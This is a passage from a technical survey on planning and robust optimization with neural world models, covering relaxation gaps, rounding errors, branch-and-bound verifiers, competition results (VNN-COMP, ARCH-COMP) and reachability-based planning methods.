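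*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes one neuron at a time, but treats the neuron's output as a function of its individual inputs rather than only their sum. This takes it outside the family of methods that the barrier limits. Its fast propagation method verified more than the best possible method within the barrier. However, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) notes that the full relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities, and that it does worse overall than the simpler relaxation when the verifier also splits Z into parts.

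Semidefinite relaxations instead use the fact that h = ReLU(s) is equivalent to h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h(h − s) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, so the method replaces each product with a new variable and arranges these in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that any matrix of actual products satisfies. Because the matrix includes products of different neurons, it captures some of the dependence between them. For 1,000 neurons, it has about 500,000 distinct entries. Anderson, Ma and colleagues describe these relaxations as tighter than the linear program but more computationally demanding, and still not exact.

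Given the hardness results, no relaxation is likely to be both exact and fast for every network, so the planner has to decide how much computation a smaller gap is worth.

### What makes the gap larger

A wider uncertainty set usually increases the gap. The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at s = 0, where the difference is u|l|/(u − l). Doubling both l and u doubles this difference. A wider set also lets more neurons switch. In the example at x = 0.7, suppose z lies between −r and r. With the best slope, the bound is exact for r = 0.5, 0.25 too high for r = 0.8 and 0.45 too high for r = 1, but it is exact again at r = 2.

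Salman and colleagues' results for the ordinarily trained network show the same effect. With pixel changes of up to 0.02, gradient ascent found errors on 10.06% of images, and the linear program gave an upper bound of 26.41%. At 0.03 the figures were 20.37% and 65.70%. At 0.05 the upper bound was 97.95%, which is almost no guarantee.

Depth widens the gap because each layer's lines depend on limits from the layers before. Bertsimas and colleagues give this as a reason for their convex-concave split, which doesn't need separate limits for each layer. Suppose the network in the example had one more neuron, ReLU(f − 1.8), to measure how far the harm exceeds the limit. At x = 0.7 this neuron is always 0. But the linear bounds allow f to reach 2.25, so the verifier's upper bound for the neuron is 0.45. If the next layer multiplies it by 10, the error becomes 4.5.

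The tightness of the bounds also depends on how the world model was trained. Ordinary training optimizes for accurate predictions and does nothing to keep neurons from switching or to tighten their bounds. A planner who trains the world model can include the bound in the training objective, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Choosing a decision with an upper bound

Optimizing against an adversarial search favours decisions where the search misses the most harm. Optimizing against an upper bound has the opposite tendency. Let U(x) = φ(x) + g(x) be the bound, where g(x) is the relaxation gap. If x̂ minimizes U and x* minimizes φ, then

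φ(x̂) ≤ U(x̂) ≤ U(x*) = φ(x*) + g(x*).

The true worst case at x̂ is never above the reported one, and it exceeds the best achievable worst case by at most the gap at x*. The planner therefore tends to choose decisions that are easy to verify.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic

The proofs behind these bounds assume exact real arithmetic. Li and colleagues, for example, describe their verifier as solving problems over the real numbers. Computers round almost every result, so the program that runs differs slightly from the network in the proof.

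The difference can matter. Let N = 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, and suppose a network predicts the harm

1 + z − (ReLU(z + N) − N).

In exact arithmetic this equals 1 for every z between −1 and 1, and linear bounds prove it. Single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use, cannot represent N + 1 and rounds it to N. At z = 1 the computer therefore gets 0 for the part in brackets and predicts a harm of 2, over the limit of 1.8.

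Weights this large are unusual, but smaller errors add up. If a neuron adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 100, rounding in single precision can change the sum by up to about 0.006. The result can also depend on the order of the additions, which may differ between machines. These errors matter especially in planning, because optimization tends to push x until the bound equals the limit, leaving no margin for error.

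Rounding causes two separate errors. The verifier's own calculations can round an upper bound below its true value, which the verifier can prevent by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. The network's calculations also round. To allow for this, the planner can prove a bound on the network's total rounding error that holds for any order of the additions, and subtract it from c as they would subtract the model error ε.

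## Exact worst cases by branch and bound and by cutting sets

A linear bound that is too loose over the whole uncertainty set is often tight enough over smaller parts of it. Branch and bound exploits this to close the relaxation gap. To decide whether a fixed decision x is safe, a verifier takes these steps:

1. Compute a sound upper bound on the harm over all of Z. If it is at most c, x is safe.
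2. Otherwise, search for a harmful z. If the search finds a harm above c, x is unsafe.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split Z into two parts and repeat steps 1 and 2 on each.
4. Discard every part whose upper bound is at most c, and split the others again.

The decision is safe once no parts remain. To compute φ(x) itself, the verifier compares each part's upper bound with the largest harm found so far instead of with c. It next splits the part with the highest bound, and it stops when no bound exceeds that harm by more than a chosen tolerance.

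### One split in the running example

At x = 0.7, the best linear bound for the three-neuron network is 2.25, while the true worst case is 1.8. Suppose the verifier splits Z at z = 0.

For z between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always on and the other two are always off, so the network equals x − z and its maximum is 1 + x.

For z between 0 and 1, the third neuron is always on and contributes −z. The first two can still switch, but their sums now cover a shorter range, so their upper lines are lower: x(1 − z) for the first and 4xz for the second. Adding the three terms gives

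f(x, z) ≤ x + (3x − 1)z,

which is at most the larger of x and 4x − 1. Taking the larger bound of the two parts gives max(1 + x, 4x − 1). This is exactly φ(x), so one split raises the largest certified action from 0.52 to 0.7.

How much a split lowers the bound depends on its position. At x = 0.7, splitting at z = −0.9 lowers the bound only from 2.25 to 2.17, because the larger part is almost all of Z.

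The number of splits also depends on the margin between φ(x) and c. At x = 0.5 the linear bound is 1.75, so the verifier needs no split. A planner who pushes x as far as the limit allows leaves no margin, and in a larger network the verifier may then have to split the region near the worst z into very small parts. Optimizing x therefore tends to lead to the decisions that take longest to verify.

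According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, can process tens of thousands of parts at once on graphics processors.

### Splitting on neurons

Splitting the ranges of the unknowns suits problems with few unknowns, because halving every range once produces 1,024 parts for 10 unknowns and more than a billion for 30. For a network with thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on a neuron instead. In one part the neuron's sum s must be at least 0, so its output is s, and in the other s must be at most 0, so its output is 0.

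Once every neuron has a fixed state, a linear program gives the exact worst case for that part. If k neurons can switch, there are at most 2ᵏ parts, so the method always finishes, but 2ᵏ grows quickly with k. The method is practical only when the bounds eliminate most combinations of states before the verifier has fixed many neurons.

Fixing a neuron's state helps only if the verifier also restricts the inputs to those that produce that state. At x = 0.7, if the verifier fixes the third neuron's state but still lets z range from −1 to 1, the bound is 2.7 with the neuron on and 2.8 with it off, both worse than the original 2.25.

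*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the missing condition to bound propagation. If a part requires s ≥ 0, then βs ≥ 0 there for any β ≥ 0. Adding βs to the upper bound therefore never lowers it at permitted values of z, so the bound stays valid. For a part with s ≤ 0, the verifier subtracts βs instead. It makes either adjustment when the backward pass reaches the neuron, then continues as before. The multiplier β is another dual variable, and a gradient method can tune it together with the slopes α.

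In the example, the part with the third neuron on has

f(0.7, z) ≤ 2.25 + (β − 0.45)z,

and β = 0.45 brings the bound down from 2.7 to 2.25. That is no better than before the split, because the lines for the first two neurons still assume that z can be anywhere in Z. The verifier can use β to update their limits as well. The sum x − z is at most x − z + βz when z ≥ 0, and β = 1 turns this into x, so the upper limit falls from 1 + x to x. The new limits give the same lines as the split at z = 0.

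| Treatment of the third neuron at x = 0.7 | Bound with the neuron on | Bound with the neuron off |
|---|---|---|
| Fix its state but ignore the condition on z | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Add β but keep the old limits on the other neurons | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Add β and recompute those limits | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Recomputing the limits in every part takes more time, so a verifier can compute either a few tight bounds or many loose ones in the same time.

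### The mixed-integer encoding

A planner can also hand the inner maximization to a standard mixed-integer solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) do this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For a neuron whose sum s lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ ua, h ≤ s − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h = s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0. Either way h equals ReLU(s), so the program's maximum is exactly φ(x).

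The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation from the previous section. At x = 0.7 in the example, the first solution has a harm of 2.25, with a = ½ for the first two neurons. The solver then fixes one of these variables at 0 and then at 1, which is branch and bound on neurons with linear programs as the bounds. Loose values of l and u leave the final answer correct but weaken the relaxation, so the solver needs more splits. α,β-CROWN therefore uses this encoding only for smaller networks, and first computes tight values of l and u by bound propagation.

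The encoding works for a fixed x. Making x another variable would not solve the robust problem, because the solver would then choose the decision that does the most harm.

### What verifiers can solve in practice

Developers compare their verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing for a time-out, a crash or the answer "unknown". A benchmark is a group of related instances, and the organizers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

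Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. The table shows the six highest-ranked tools.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Share solved | Incorrect answers |
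|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 52.7% | 1 |

Like α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck runs branch and bound on a graphics processor. It was written in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

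α,β-CROWN left 208 instances, or 6.2%, without an answer. More than half of these came from two image benchmarks, with 77 from vision transformers and 40 from classifiers trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The overall share depends heavily on which instances the organizers include. Nearly a third of them concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allow only a few pixels to change. It settled 123 of 200 instances for vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. The organizers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed instances that were easy to prove or refute.

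One benchmark closely resembles planning with a neural world model. Each of its networks combines a drone's controller with a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's dynamics, and the combined system has six inputs. The verifier must show that a measure of distance from the target state falls at every step. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, under time limits averaging 27 seconds, while no other tool proved any instance.

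Another benchmark encodes random logic puzzles with up to 100 unknowns, much like the construction used to prove the hardness theorems. Four tools solved all 100 instances. The theorems still hold, but current solvers can evidently solve random puzzles of this size.

Other cases are harder, however. Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained to be verifiable, and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The verifier timed out on 5.0% of the properties overall and on 14.3% of those for the worst network.

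### How far to trust the answers

The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They do not check proofs, so a tool that wrongly claims safety loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark excludes most instances where gradient ascent found a counterexample, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof on this benchmark. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

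SobolBox searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as verified if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, because the search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. SobolBox still earned full marks on two benchmarks.

Checking counterexamples was also difficult. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. It gives two sets of scores, one with no tolerance and one allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. On CIFAR-100, NNV came first under the strict rule with 190 claimed proofs, but the tolerant rule counted 19 of those claims as incorrect and put NNV last.

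For 2026, the organizers required the input of every counterexample to lie exactly inside the permitted set, and ran the network in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that breaks the property without any tolerance overrides any claim of a proof. One that breaks it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earns full points but doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof, so two contradictory answers can both score. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since the reference computation rounds too.

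The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. For branch and bound, a proof could be a list, possibly very long, of the parts of Z with their values of α and β. The checker would confirm that the parts cover Z and repeat one bound calculation for each part.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 of 2,699 regular instances, or 95.4%. The lower share in 2026 reflects the addition of harder benchmarks. On the 2026 versions of the 16 benchmarks used in 2025, it solved 96.5%. Most of the gain came from CIFAR-100, where it went from 129 to 160 out of 200, but the instances changed between the years, so part of the difference may be chance.

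### The cutting-set method

An exact verifier evaluates one decision at a time. To choose the best decision, the planner can combine it with a method that Blankenship and Falk (1976) described in *Infinitely Constrained Optimization Problems* and that Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) developed further in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*:

1. Start with a short list S of values of z, such as the nominal value alone.
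2. Find the cheapest x that satisfies f(x, z) ≤ c for every z in S.
3. For this x, find the z in Z that does the most harm.
4. If that harm is at most c, stop and return x. Otherwise add z to S and go back to step 2.

In the running example, let S initially contain only z = 0. The constraint is x ≤ 1.8, so the planner picks x = 1. The worst case for this decision is a harm of 3, at z = 1. Adding z = 1 to S adds the constraint 4x − 1 ≤ 1.8, and the planner picks x = 0.7. The worst-case harm is now 1.8, which meets the limit, so the method stops with the best robust decision after checking two candidates.

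If the second and third steps both find global optima, the method returns an optimal robust decision whenever it stops. Every robust decision satisfies the constraints for the values in S, so the lowest objective value for S is no higher than that of any robust decision. When the method stops, the decision that attains this value is itself robust, so it is optimal among robust decisions.

The loop could continue forever, with ever smaller violations. Allowing a small tolerance ε prevents this if the set of possible decisions is bounded and f changes by at most L when x moves by one unit. Suppose a decision exceeds the limit by more than ε at some z. The method adds that z to S, so the harm there is at most c for every later decision. Each later decision must therefore be more than ε/L away from the earlier one. A bounded set has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the method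 eventually finds a decision whose worst case is at most c + ε. In the example, L is 5 and ε = 0.01 gives an upper bound of about 500 rounds, though the method needed only two. To meet the original limit c, the planner can replace c with c − ε in the second step.

### Why a local search proves nothing here

If the third step uses gradient ascent from z = 0 instead of the global solver, the loop adds z = −1 to S and then stops at x = 0.8, the same unsafe decision that gradient ascent accepted earlier.

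The loop ends the same way whether the decision is safe or the search has missed the worst case.

No amount of such searching can guarantee a safe decision. If the search uses only the values and slopes of f at the points it visits, it visits finitely many values of z, so some short interval inside Z contains none of them. We can add a tall, narrow spike to the network over that interval. With one unknown, this takes three neurons, k ReLU(z − p) − 2k ReLU(z − p − r) + k ReLU(z − p − 2r), whose sum is zero outside the interval from p to p + 2r and reaches kr at its midpoint. The search gets the same values and slopes as before, so the loop returns the same x, which is unsafe for large enough k.

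Branch and bound can rule out a spike because its upper bound covers all of Z. The loop may stop only when that bound is at most c, not when the search fails to find a violation.

The planner doesn't need an exact solver in every round. Any z with harm above c is a valid addition to S, so a quick search can supply new values until it finds no more. The exact solver then checks the current decision and either certifies it or returns a z that the search missed.

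### When the outer problem is also hard

The second step is also hard if f is not convex in x. Each value in S adds a separate copy of the network to the outer problem. With 20 values and 1,000 neurons that can switch, a mixed-integer encoding has 20,000 on–off variables, and the planner has to solve the problem again each time S grows.

If the inner solver misses the worst case, the planner may accept an unsafe decision. If the outer solver finds only a local optimum, a decision that passes an exact inner check is still safe, but a better safe decision may exist. A local outer solver may also fail to find any feasible decision when one exists.

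In *An exact method for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems*, Bertsimas and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring f to be convex in x for every z. The outer problem is then convex, and only the inner one is nonconvex, where f is a sum of products of linear and concave functions of z. For each part of Z, their reformulation-perspectification relaxation gives an upper bound and a local search gives a lower bound. The method then splits the part with the highest upper bound along a plane chosen using the relaxation's solution.

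To choose the initial list S, they first solve the whole problem with the relaxation in place of the exact worst case, which gives a cautious decision. They then start S with the values of z that are most harmful for that decision. Random values would also work but might take more rounds.

The three-neuron network belongs to their class. ReLU(s) is the largest value of us for u between 0 and 1, so the worst case is the maximum over z, u₁ and u₂ of

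u₁(x − z) + 4u₂(x + z − 1) − ReLU(z).

The first two terms are products of linear functions of the unknowns, and the last is concave. This would not work if a neuron containing x had a negative weight, because f would then generally not be convex in x.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on a robust geometric program and on a linear program with errors in both the data and the implemented decision. Existing methods could not solve either problem exactly. They also solved a lot-sizing problem in which some decisions can wait until the planner has seen the uncertain values. None of the three problems involves a neural network, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with thousands of neurons.

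Marousi and Charitopoulos address quadratic programs that are nonconvex in x and have convex uncertainty sets. They apply branch and bound to the decision and add constraints for harmful values of z within the same search, so they don't have to restart a global solver every time the list S grows.

The same tools work when the neural network describes the uncertainty set instead of the harm. In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Goerigk and Kurtz (2020) train a network to map past observations close to a central point. Z contains every z that the network maps to within a chosen distance of that point, so it can follow irregular patterns in the data and need not be convex. A mixed-integer program finds the worst z in this set, and a cutting-set loop chooses the decision. The certificate depends on whether the learned set contains the values that will occur.

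### Training on counterexamples

In control engineering, x is often a neural controller's weights and z is the system's starting state. Engineers train the controller, look for states where it fails, add these to the training data and retrain. This is called counterexample-guided synthesis, and Li and colleagues recommend it for training a controller together with a function that certifies its safety or stability.

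The loop resembles the cutting-set method, but gradient training replaces the exact outer step. The new weights may still fail on some of the listed states, and training may never find weights that work even if they exist. The final controller is safe only if it passes a sound check. Running that check only after training saves computation, but a controller that fails it needs more training.

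## Planning over many steps against certified bounds

Most plans are sequences of actions. To predict where a sequence leads, the planner applies the world model once per action and feeds each predicted state into the next prediction. The decision x is the whole sequence, and the uncertain parameter z may be the starting state, a disturbance at each step, or both. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time for some allowed z. A plan is robust if none of its reachable sets contains an unsafe state.

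Computing the exact reachable set of a neural network is as hard as computing an exact worst case, so planners compute an enclosure, a larger set with a simple shape that provably contains the reachable set.

### Optimizing against an enclosure

If every enclosure avoids the unsafe states, so does every reachable set. Requiring the enclosures to avoid the unsafe states is therefore a safe approximation, meaning that any plan that satisfies the requirement is robust in the model. As with a single prediction, this favours plans that are easy to bound, and over many steps there may be no plan that satisfies it.

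The three-neuron network shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the planner holds x fixed for several steps, and the harm at each step determines the next value of the unknown:

zₜ₊₁ = f(x, zₜ) − 0.8, with z₀ between −1 and 1.

The harm must stay at or below 1.8 at every step. At x = 0.7, the harm at the first step is between 0.1 and 1.8, so the next z is between −0.7 and 1. This range lies inside the original interval, so the harm never exceeds 1.8. The best robust action is still 0.7.

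| Method at x = 0.7 | Bound at step 1 | Bound at step 2 | Bound at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.5 | 16.1 | 65.2 |
| Best lines, passing on an interval for z | 2.25 | 3.15 | 5.85 |
| Best lines, splitting at z = 0 in every step | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Exact worst case | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In the second row, the relaxation gap at the first step is 0.45, so the verifier allows values of z up to 1.45. The system never reaches the highest of these values, but the next bound still has to cover them.

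Choosing a weaker action doesn't help. Without splitting, x must be at most 0.52 to pass the first step, and no action above zero also passes the second. At x = 0.4, the lower bound on the harm is −0.8, so the lower bound on z is −1.6, where the harm is 2.0. The true lower limit on the harm is −0.6, which gives z = −1.4 and a harm of exactly 1.8. Every action up to 0.7 is safe at every step, but a planner who relies on these bounds would accept only doing nothing.

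### The wrapping effect

Enclosures can also grow when the model is not a neural network. Suppose a robot records how far ahead and how far to the left an obstacle is, each to within 0.1 m. The possible positions form a square. When the robot turns 45 degrees on the spot, the square becomes a diamond in the robot's coordinates, and the smallest box around the diamond extends 0.14 m from its centre in each direction. If the robot turns another 45 degrees, a verifier that kept only the box must rotate all of it, including corners that the obstacle cannot occupy, so the new box extends 0.2 m.

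After eight turns the robot faces its original direction and the true uncertainty is 0.1 m again, but the box now extends 1.6 m. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it comes from repeatedly enclosing a set in a shape that doesn't fit it.

The amount of wrapping depends on the plan. A straight route has no turns and so causes no wrapping, but on a winding route the boxes can cover the whole path with positions the obstacle could never occupy. A planner that relies on boxes may therefore choose a longer straight route even if the winding one is just as safe.

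### Taylor models

A Taylor model avoids much of this growth by recording how the current state depends on the original unknowns. It consists of a polynomial in those unknowns plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error.

In the robot example, the polynomial is linear: position = c + Az, where z is the original error in the two coordinates. Each turn rotates c and A. After eight turns, A is back to its starting value, and the uncertainty is exactly 0.1 m.

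Nonlinear operations add to the remainder. For example, (1 + z)(1 − z) equals 1 − z². If z is between −1 and 1, a linear Taylor model keeps the 1 and covers −z² with the interval from −1 to 0. This gives a range of 0 to 1, which is exact because the two terms in z cancel. Interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and gives 0 to 4. But the remainders in a Taylor model are themselves intervals, so they still accumulate and wrap over a long plan.

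The same method encloses a simulator if its equations are available. Suppose the state s follows a differential equation, which gives the rate of change of s as a function of s. For a short time interval, the verifier takes these steps:

1. Construct a polynomial that approximates s as a function of its starting value and the time.
2. Add a trial remainder I.
3. Insert the polynomial plus I into the equation and integrate over time.
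4. If the result lies within the polynomial plus I, the true solution does too. Otherwise, widen I and try again.

Take the equation ds/dt = −s, with a starting value s₀ between 0.9 and 1.1 and a time interval of 0.1. The polynomial s₀(1 − t) and a trial remainder of ±0.01 produce a new remainder between −0.001 and 0.0065. The new remainder lies inside the trial one, which proves the enclosure, so the verifier can keep the smaller interval.

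The enclosure contains the exact solution of the equation, but most simulators approximate that solution with finite time steps. If the guarantee must cover the simulator's own output, the verifier can enclose each simulator update directly, as it would for a neural network.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines Taylor models with CROWN, the linear bound propagation method. It requires the upper and lower bounding lines for a network to have the same slope. The network's output is then a linear function plus an interval, which is again a Taylor model, so the dependence on z carries over from one step to the next. Shen and Chou write that earlier tools typically reduced the Taylor model to intervals before applying CROWN, which discards that dependence.

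### How far current tools get

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, has a category for systems with known equations and a neural network controller. Each tool must prove that the system stays safe or reaches a goal from every starting state in a given box. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows results for three of the tools on six instances.

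| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables, 50 control steps | 33 s | 3,466 s | only for a starting box 1% as wide |
| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, controller trained on sets | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | only for a starting box 40% as wide | no proof | no proof |
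| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no proof | only for half the range of speeds |

The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as adjusting its output continuously, while the benchmarks update it at fixed intervals. This changes the result for a single pendulum, where the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification but immrax found a trajectory that violates it. Both results can be correct because they concern different models.

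Long sequences of control steps make verification difficult even for small networks. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequency makes the enclosures more conservative. CORA's proof covers a starting box 40% as wide in each of four dimensions, which is only 2.6% of the original volume. Simulations of the docking spacecraft looked stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of that benchmark to its nonlinear safety condition.

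None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle far larger networks when each network runs only once. The four tools solved essentially the same instances as in 2025, so most of the year's progress was in speed.

### Planning with reachable sets

The competition tools can take minutes to analyse a finished controller. A robot that replans several times a second needs enclosures for many candidate plans in a fraction of a second. Shen and Chou's software, DiffReach, computes these enclosures in parallel on a graphics processor. To make this possible, it limits Taylor models to a linear polynomial plus, optionally, a restricted second-order term, so that every enclosure has the same number of coefficients.

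In their planning problem, the robot estimates its state as ŝ₀, and each coordinate of the true state may differ from the estimate by up to ε. For a sequence of actions x, let ŝₜ be the state predicted from the estimate and Rₜ(x) the enclosure at step t. The planner wants to

minimize the sum of cost(ŝₜ, xₜ) over all steps, subject to G(Rₜ(x)) ≥ 0 at every step.

The function G measures the safety margin of a whole set, such as its distance from an obstacle. The planner optimizes the cost only for the nominal trajectory, which starts from the estimated state, but it requires safety in every case.

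However, the algorithm only discourages unsafe reachable sets and can still choose a plan that violates the constraint. It samples many action sequences, adds a penalty of C times the margin violation to the cost of each, and refines the best one with gradients. With C = 10, a plan that costs 5 and violates the margin by 0.2 has a total cost of 7, so the algorithm prefers it to a safe plan that costs 8. The planner therefore still has to check that G is nonnegative for the chosen plan. This check takes almost no extra time because the enclosures are already available, but the robot needs a safe fallback in case the plan fails the check.

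Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with CROWN on a randomly initialized network over ten steps. CROWN's enclosures were slightly tighter because it propagated bounds through all the steps jointly, but DiffReach was about 100 times as fast. They then tried two ways of tightening the enclosures. Splitting the starting set into 8 parts reduced the volume from 91.94 to 27.56 and increased the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty steps of gradient refinement reduced the volume further, to 18.18, but took 108 milliseconds. Because refinement is too slow to apply to every candidate, the planner refines only the best one.

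The largest test involved six quadrotors connected by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables. The enclosures covered 100 steps of 0.02 seconds and allowed for errors of 0.05 in positions and velocities. In the position dimensions, they were on average 1.37 times as large as the sets covered by 100,000 simulated trajectories. Simulated trajectories can only underestimate the reachable set, so the enclosures overestimate it by at most this factor on average. Computing them took 0.2 seconds, less than a tenth of the time needed for the simulations.

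The number of variables matters less than how they interact. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the enclosure of the hand's position was 1.8 times as wide as the simulated set in one direction and 2.0 times as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4.

Longer horizons were a bigger problem. Shen and Chou made the quadrotor tests five times as long and compared the volume of the enclosures with that of densely sampled sets.

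| Quadrotor model | Median volume ratio, original length | Median volume ratio, five times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Learned step-by-step model | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Continuous equations with neural controller | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| The same, split into 8 parts | 1.9 | 6.2 |

The learned model predicts only the quadrotor's position, while the continuous equations have 12 state variables, including angles and rotation rates. With these equations, the enclosures became infinite for 42% of trajectories, and splitting reduced this to 24%. The medians exclude these failures, so they understate the problem.

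In planning tests with large disturbances, reachability-aware planning with specially trained models succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinary models. With small disturbances, there was little difference. The planner also controlled a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, replanning about 10 times a second, or 5 with gradient refinement, though Shen and Chou describe the hardware evaluation as qualitative. All the guarantees apply only to the learned dynamics. Shen and Chou suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model's error to the enclosures.

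### Bounds that only guide the search

*BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses bounds to find good plans rather than to certify them. The planning problem has no uncertain parameter, but it is hard to solve because the cost can have many local minima over long action sequences. The method applies branch and bound, splitting the space of action sequences into boxes and discarding any box whose lower bound on the cost is above the cost of the best plan found so far.

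With sound bounds, the method would never discard the best plan. But over 20 steps, sound bounds become so loose that they rule out very little. Shen and colleagues therefore stop the backward pass at an intermediate layer instead of continuing to the actions. Stopping early would by itself leave the bound valid, but they also set each neuron's limits to the smallest and largest values observed in samples. A neuron can exceed those limits for an action they didn't sample, so the resulting bound may be wrong.

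This trade-off is reasonable for the method's purpose. A wrong bound may lead the method to discard the best plan, but the method computes the cost of the plan it returns by running the model rather than from the bounds.

The same shortcut would be dangerous for inner maximization. In the one-step version of the running example, suppose a verifier takes the limits on the neurons from samples at z = −1, −0.5 and 0. At x = 0.8, the first neuron is on and the other two are off in all three samples, so the verifier treats the network as 0.8 − z. The maximum over Z is then 1.8 and the decision passes, although the true worst case is 2.2.

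Shen and colleagues tested their search method, BaB-ND, on a function with up to 100 dimensions and 16 local minima in each. It found the best value in at least 98 of the 100 dimensions. They also compared it with mixed-integer programming on robot-pushing problems with 36 combinations of model size and horizon. The mixed-integer solver found an optimal plan for 6, a suboptimal plan for 3, and no plan within 300 seconds for the other 27. BaB-ND handled models with over 500,000 parameters and a 20-step horizon. The comparison is tilted in BaB-ND's favour because only the mixed-integer solver can prove that a plan is optimal.

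α,β-CROWN can do a similar search with sound bounds, according to Li and colleagues. The planner then also learns how far the best plan found could be from the optimum, although over long horizons this gap may be too large to be useful.

### Training a controller with a multi-step proof

Engineers can train a controller in advance and prove it safe for many starting states, instead of searching for a new plan each time. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers and prove them safe over K steps of a neural world model. If they required the proof to cover all K steps from the start of training, the enclosures for the untrained controller would probably be too wide to guide the training.

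They therefore divide training into K phases, and in phase k they aim for a proof that covers the first k steps. A controller that improves at step k may become unsafe at an earlier one, so they store states that came close to being unsafe and keep training on them. They also verify incrementally, reusing information from earlier runs.

A single controller may not be provably safe for every starting state, so Wu and colleagues train several, each for a subset of those states. Each proof then covers a smaller set, which usually makes the enclosures tighter.

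A K-step proof doesn't cover step K + 1 unless the final enclosure lies inside the set of starting states that the same controller can handle, because the proof then applies again from there. In the running example, this happens at x = 0.7 after one step.

### Controllers that use a camera

A controller that receives camera images needs another kind of world model, one that predicts what the camera will show. The verifier can then follow a complete cycle in which the current state and conditions determine an image, the controller chooses an action from it, and the equations of motion give the next state.

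*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes several earlier attempts to verify such systems. Katz and colleagues (2022) replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, which varies its images using random numbers that have no physical meaning, so a proof for a range of those numbers doesn't correspond to a clear range of real conditions. Geng and colleagues (2025) used a world model that produces only one image for each state, so it can't represent changes in lighting.

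Akinwande and colleagues train an image generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting. The uncertainty set is then a box of conditions that an engineer can interpret. They use only operations that standard verifiers can bound, and allow the conditions to change independently at every step. This covers all real sequences of conditions, but also impossible ones, such as weather that changes 20 times a second.

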